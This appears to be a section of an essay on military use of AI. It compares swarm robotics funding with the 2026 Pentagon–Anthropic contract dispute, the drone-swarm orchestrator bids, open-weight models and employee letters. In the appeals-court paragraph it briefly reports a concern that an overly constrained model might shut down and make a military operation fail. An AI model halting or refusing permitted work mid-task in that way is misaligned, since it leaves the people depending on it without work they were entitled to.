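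In swarm robotics, military sponsors mostly influenced which problems researchers worked on, such as coordination under jamming. The Pentagon has much less of this influence over companies that don't need its money to do research. It can still set the terms on which it buys and disrupt a company's relationships with its other customers, and it did both to Anthropic in 2026.

### "Any lawful use"

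Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court's account of the dispute.

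Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, barred other contractors from subcontracting to it, and ordered its products removed within 180 days. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

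The courts disagreed about the two designations. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 20 Morse predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit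 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Other companies took the work. Hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its tools on the Pentagon's classified systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal required "human responsibility for the use of force." According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies by May 1: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI.

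Benjamin Kuipers, who turned down military money for robotics, lost a source of grants and had to change his research topic for a time. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, a risk that professors generally don't face. But Anthropic could also bargain with a finished product that the Pentagon was already using, which Kuipers never had.

### Who bid for swarm work

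The AI companies' most direct connection to drone swarms is the Pentagon's $100 million contest for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let a commander direct a mixed fleet of drones in plain language. At least four of the companies sought a role in it.

| Company | Result | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not selected | Translating a commander's intent into instructions and coordinating the fleet |
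| OpenAI | Partner in two selected bids | Translating voice commands into instructions |
| SpaceX and xAI | Selected | Work on the whole project |
| Google | Selected, then withdrew | Not public |

Anthropic submitted its bid while it was arguing with the Pentagon about the company's two prohibitions. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, reports that the company didn't think the bid broke its own rules, because a human could monitor the swarm and stop it. The bid excluded the use of AI for targeting or weapons decisions. Anthropic also wanted a joint research program with the Pentagon on how to develop and evaluate autonomous weapons safely. Nobody has publicly explained why the bid lost.

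OpenAI's limits were narrower still. Its technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority over targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). xAI accepted the broadest role, although Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) notes that Musk had earlier argued against making "new tools for killing people." Google pulled out on February 11 after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of "resourcing," according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

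Julie Adams's group at Oregon State had already worked on much the same task in DARPA's OFFSET program. Like OFFSET's university teams, OpenAI would supply one piece of a system that others assemble. The limits on its role matter because they keep a language model from choosing whom to attack, but they don't restrict the rest of the swarm. Later stages of the contest include "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination," and when the contest opened, a defense official told DIU that the new interface would directly affect the lethality of the machines. A company that translates the orders is helping to build an attack system, even if its own component never selects a target.

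The bids also suggest that frontier AI will enter swarms mainly through the systems commanders use. The most capable models run on large clusters of expensive chips, while a drone has to carry its computer and power it from a battery. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Shield AI's V-Bat, a drone that can fly in swarms. Its onboard chip has about one forty-eighth of the computing performance at which American export controls on chips began. A drone that has lost contact with its operator can't use a model in a data center, so it needs software small enough to run on board. Much of the published swarm research concerns that situation.

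### Closed models and open weights

Swarm researchers published their papers, often released their code, and then had no control over who used either. The leading AI companies mostly keep their models' weights private (the learned numbers needed to run a model) and let customers use the models under contract, which gives the companies some power over use. ArduPilot's developers could only refuse to help people who armed their software, but Anthropic could write prohibitions into a contract with the Pentagon. Hegseth thought these prohibitions important enough to remove the company.

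A company's power over how the government uses its AI depends on the contract. In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to allow use for "any lawful government purpose" and gave up any veto over the government's lawful operational decisions. The company said only that it had amended an existing deal and still opposed autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a shortened reprint of a Bloomberg report.

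Other companies publish their models' weights, and these open-weight models can spread much as the PX4 autopilot did. The best-documented military use is Chinese. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, had adapted Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Meta, whose terms prohibited military use, called this unauthorized but could not take the weights back. Days later it opened Llama to American defense agencies and contractors. The Beihang University patent filing on drone swarms also relied on an open-weight model, DeepSeek. Both are research projects, and neither shows that Chinese forces have used such a model in combat.

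The Pentagon is also interested in open models. Reflection, one of the eight companies it cleared for classified networks, is a start-up that makes them, according to DW, although Warren pointed out that it had not yet publicly released one. An army that holds the weights can run a model on its own computers, and the supplier can't switch it off or add conditions later. The Pentagon turned to PX4 for a similar reason, to avoid depending on any single contractor. The Anthropic dispute has probably made open weights more attractive to armed forces, since the appeals court's majority worried about this kind of interruption by a supplier.

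An open-weight model gives an army far more than a swarm paper does. Engineers can program neighbor averaging in an afternoon, so a published proof saves them little work. Training a frontier model costs more than most armed forces could spend on one, and publishing the weights gives away the result of that spending. Rivals can also partly copy a closed model by distillation, which means training a new model on its answers. In a 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

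### Letters from inside the companies

Swarm roboticists who refused military money mostly did so individually, while AI employees have organized inside their companies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video, about a dozen resigned, and Google gave up the contract.

Later campaigns have achieved less. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided," a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Some employees of the two companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In late April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked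 chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google's broader deal with the Pentagon became public shortly afterward.

The employees may have had less influence in 2026 because Google's rivals were signing agreements and Hegseth had just shown what could happen to a company that refused. The 2018 contract was also a single project that Google could drop without affecting much else. Similarly, the researchers' 2018 boycott of KAIST, the South Korean university, succeeded when the university had to give up very little.

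"Pacing the Frontier," the best-known letter of 2026, was about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research on new AI, and not about weapons. Employees of AI companies published it on July 28 to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that development. They wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August. Amodei signed it in the same year that his company bid to help run a drone swarm, so counting the signatories as opponents of military AI would overestimate the opposition.

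### Military money and industry money

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities to treat military funding as many of them treat industry funding. Professors who take a company's money often have to complete ethics training and submit to administrative oversight, which is supposed to prevent biased research and protect the university's reputation. Military grants get less scrutiny. Universities could still accept defense money under the proposal, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that much defense-funded research has only a loose connection to combat. They worry about autonomous weapons because academic AI research could quickly and directly lead to deadlier weapons, so they want clear rules about which military projects a university will accept.

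Rules for industry funding are designed to prevent biased results, since a drug company may want a trial to come out a certain way. The Army gained nothing from a false theorem about flocking, but military sponsors influenced which questions swarm researchers asked and later decided how to use the answers. An office that checked only for biased results would therefore have approved nearly every swarm grant.

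A reviewer who asked about purpose would quickly have found a military one in the research plan for Penn's SWARMS grant or in the call for OFFSET's first contracts. That might not persuade a university to turn down $5 million, but students would at least learn what the sponsor wanted before they joined. Penn said little about that in its public announcement of its DCIST award. Such a review would do less for frontier AI, because most of that research takes place in companies, where universities have no authority.

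### Disclosure, conditions, policies and reviews

Public grant records show who funded swarm robotics research, but disclosure rarely stopped the work. The campaign at MIT led one professor to give up a grant, and the university then closed off access to the software the campaigners had searched. The Pentagon has disclosed much less about its AI contracts, publishing almost nothing about its eight agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use." Warren asked Hegseth for the full contract language and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any company terms that it refused Anthropic. The answers would show whether OpenAI's requirement of human responsibility is binding. Publishing the terms would be easy and worth doing, but the swarm case suggests it may do little to restrain military use of AI.

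Swarm grants rarely limited what a sponsor could do with the results. The European Union's civilian-only rule limited what applicants could propose, but armies could still use the published research. Anthropic's contract prohibitions were stronger because they applied to the customer, but they lasted only until the Pentagon objected, and it found other suppliers within weeks. The argument that others will do the work anyway was more accurate for AI models than for a program manager with rare experience, such as Timothy Chung.

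A condition that applied to every supplier would be harder to get around. The European Defence Fund's ban on paying for lethal autonomous weapons does this, though only within the fund's own budget. The United States has no comparable law, and Warren noted that nothing in American law prohibits the Pentagon from using such weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but the Pentagon can change it. A statute would be better than a clause in one company's contract, and it would remove the reason for punishing a company that insists on the clause.

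**Use policies.** Companies and projects can also restrict uses for everyone in advance. Drone makers' promises have been short-lived. Auterion dropped its policy against weapons, and Exyn's promise disappeared from its website. OpenAI likewise removed its ban on military use in early 2024. ArduPilot's pledge has lasted longer, perhaps because the project has no investors who want a larger market, but Ukraine's security service used the software anyway. A policy attached to open weights is about as weak as ArduPilot's, as Meta discovered. A policy on closed models can work as long as the company is willing to lose customers over it.

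**Review before release.** Checks at a university would not have kept PX4, which began as a student project, out of weapons. An AI company is in a better position because it can test a finished model before publishing the weights, and it already knows that armed forces want such models. Deciding what to test for is hard because the ability to turn a spoken order into instructions for fifty vehicles is as useful to an ambulance service as to an army. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would concentrate on trained weapons models and military data, and leave general AI research alone. This would cover software that recognizes tanks but miss a general-purpose model that can do the same with a little extra training.

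Companies can also review individual projects, but this does little if a general contract already permits the same use. Google withdrew from the drone contest after an ethics review, which may be the only documented case of an AI company leaving swarm work on ethical grounds. Two months later, it reportedly made a deal that gave the Pentagon access to its models for any lawful purpose. Under such terms, the Pentagon could presumably use the models to develop swarm software itself, and Google would have no separate project to review.

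### Rockets and uranium

Small drone swarms would probably have reached the battlefield at about the same time without university swarm research, and no single person seems to have been indispensable. Other cases, such as rocketry, point the opposite way. The United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen during the early Cold War, when his field had suddenly become important to national security, and he went on to lead the creation of China's rocket program. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite his case as a warning against visa bans on foreign AI researchers. His story also shows that one person can carry a great deal of a technology from one country to another.

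Nuclear fission is the strongest case for withholding research results. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues at Columbia University not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result from their own graphite, chose scarce heavy water instead, and never built a working reactor. Historians disagree about how much the graphite result mattered, since Germany also gave the project far less money than the United States did. The secrecy also involved only a few academics and a measurement that was hard to get right, at a time when few laboratories in the world could have checked it.

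Frontier AI resembles both swarm robotics and nuclear fission research. The small models that steer a jammed drone are like neighbor averaging, because many groups can build them and one group's refusal delays very little. The largest models are closer to fission, since only a few companies have the money and chips to train them. These companies have so far acted separately, but if they acted together, their decisions about weights and contract terms could affect what armies have in a way that no swarm laboratory's decisions could.
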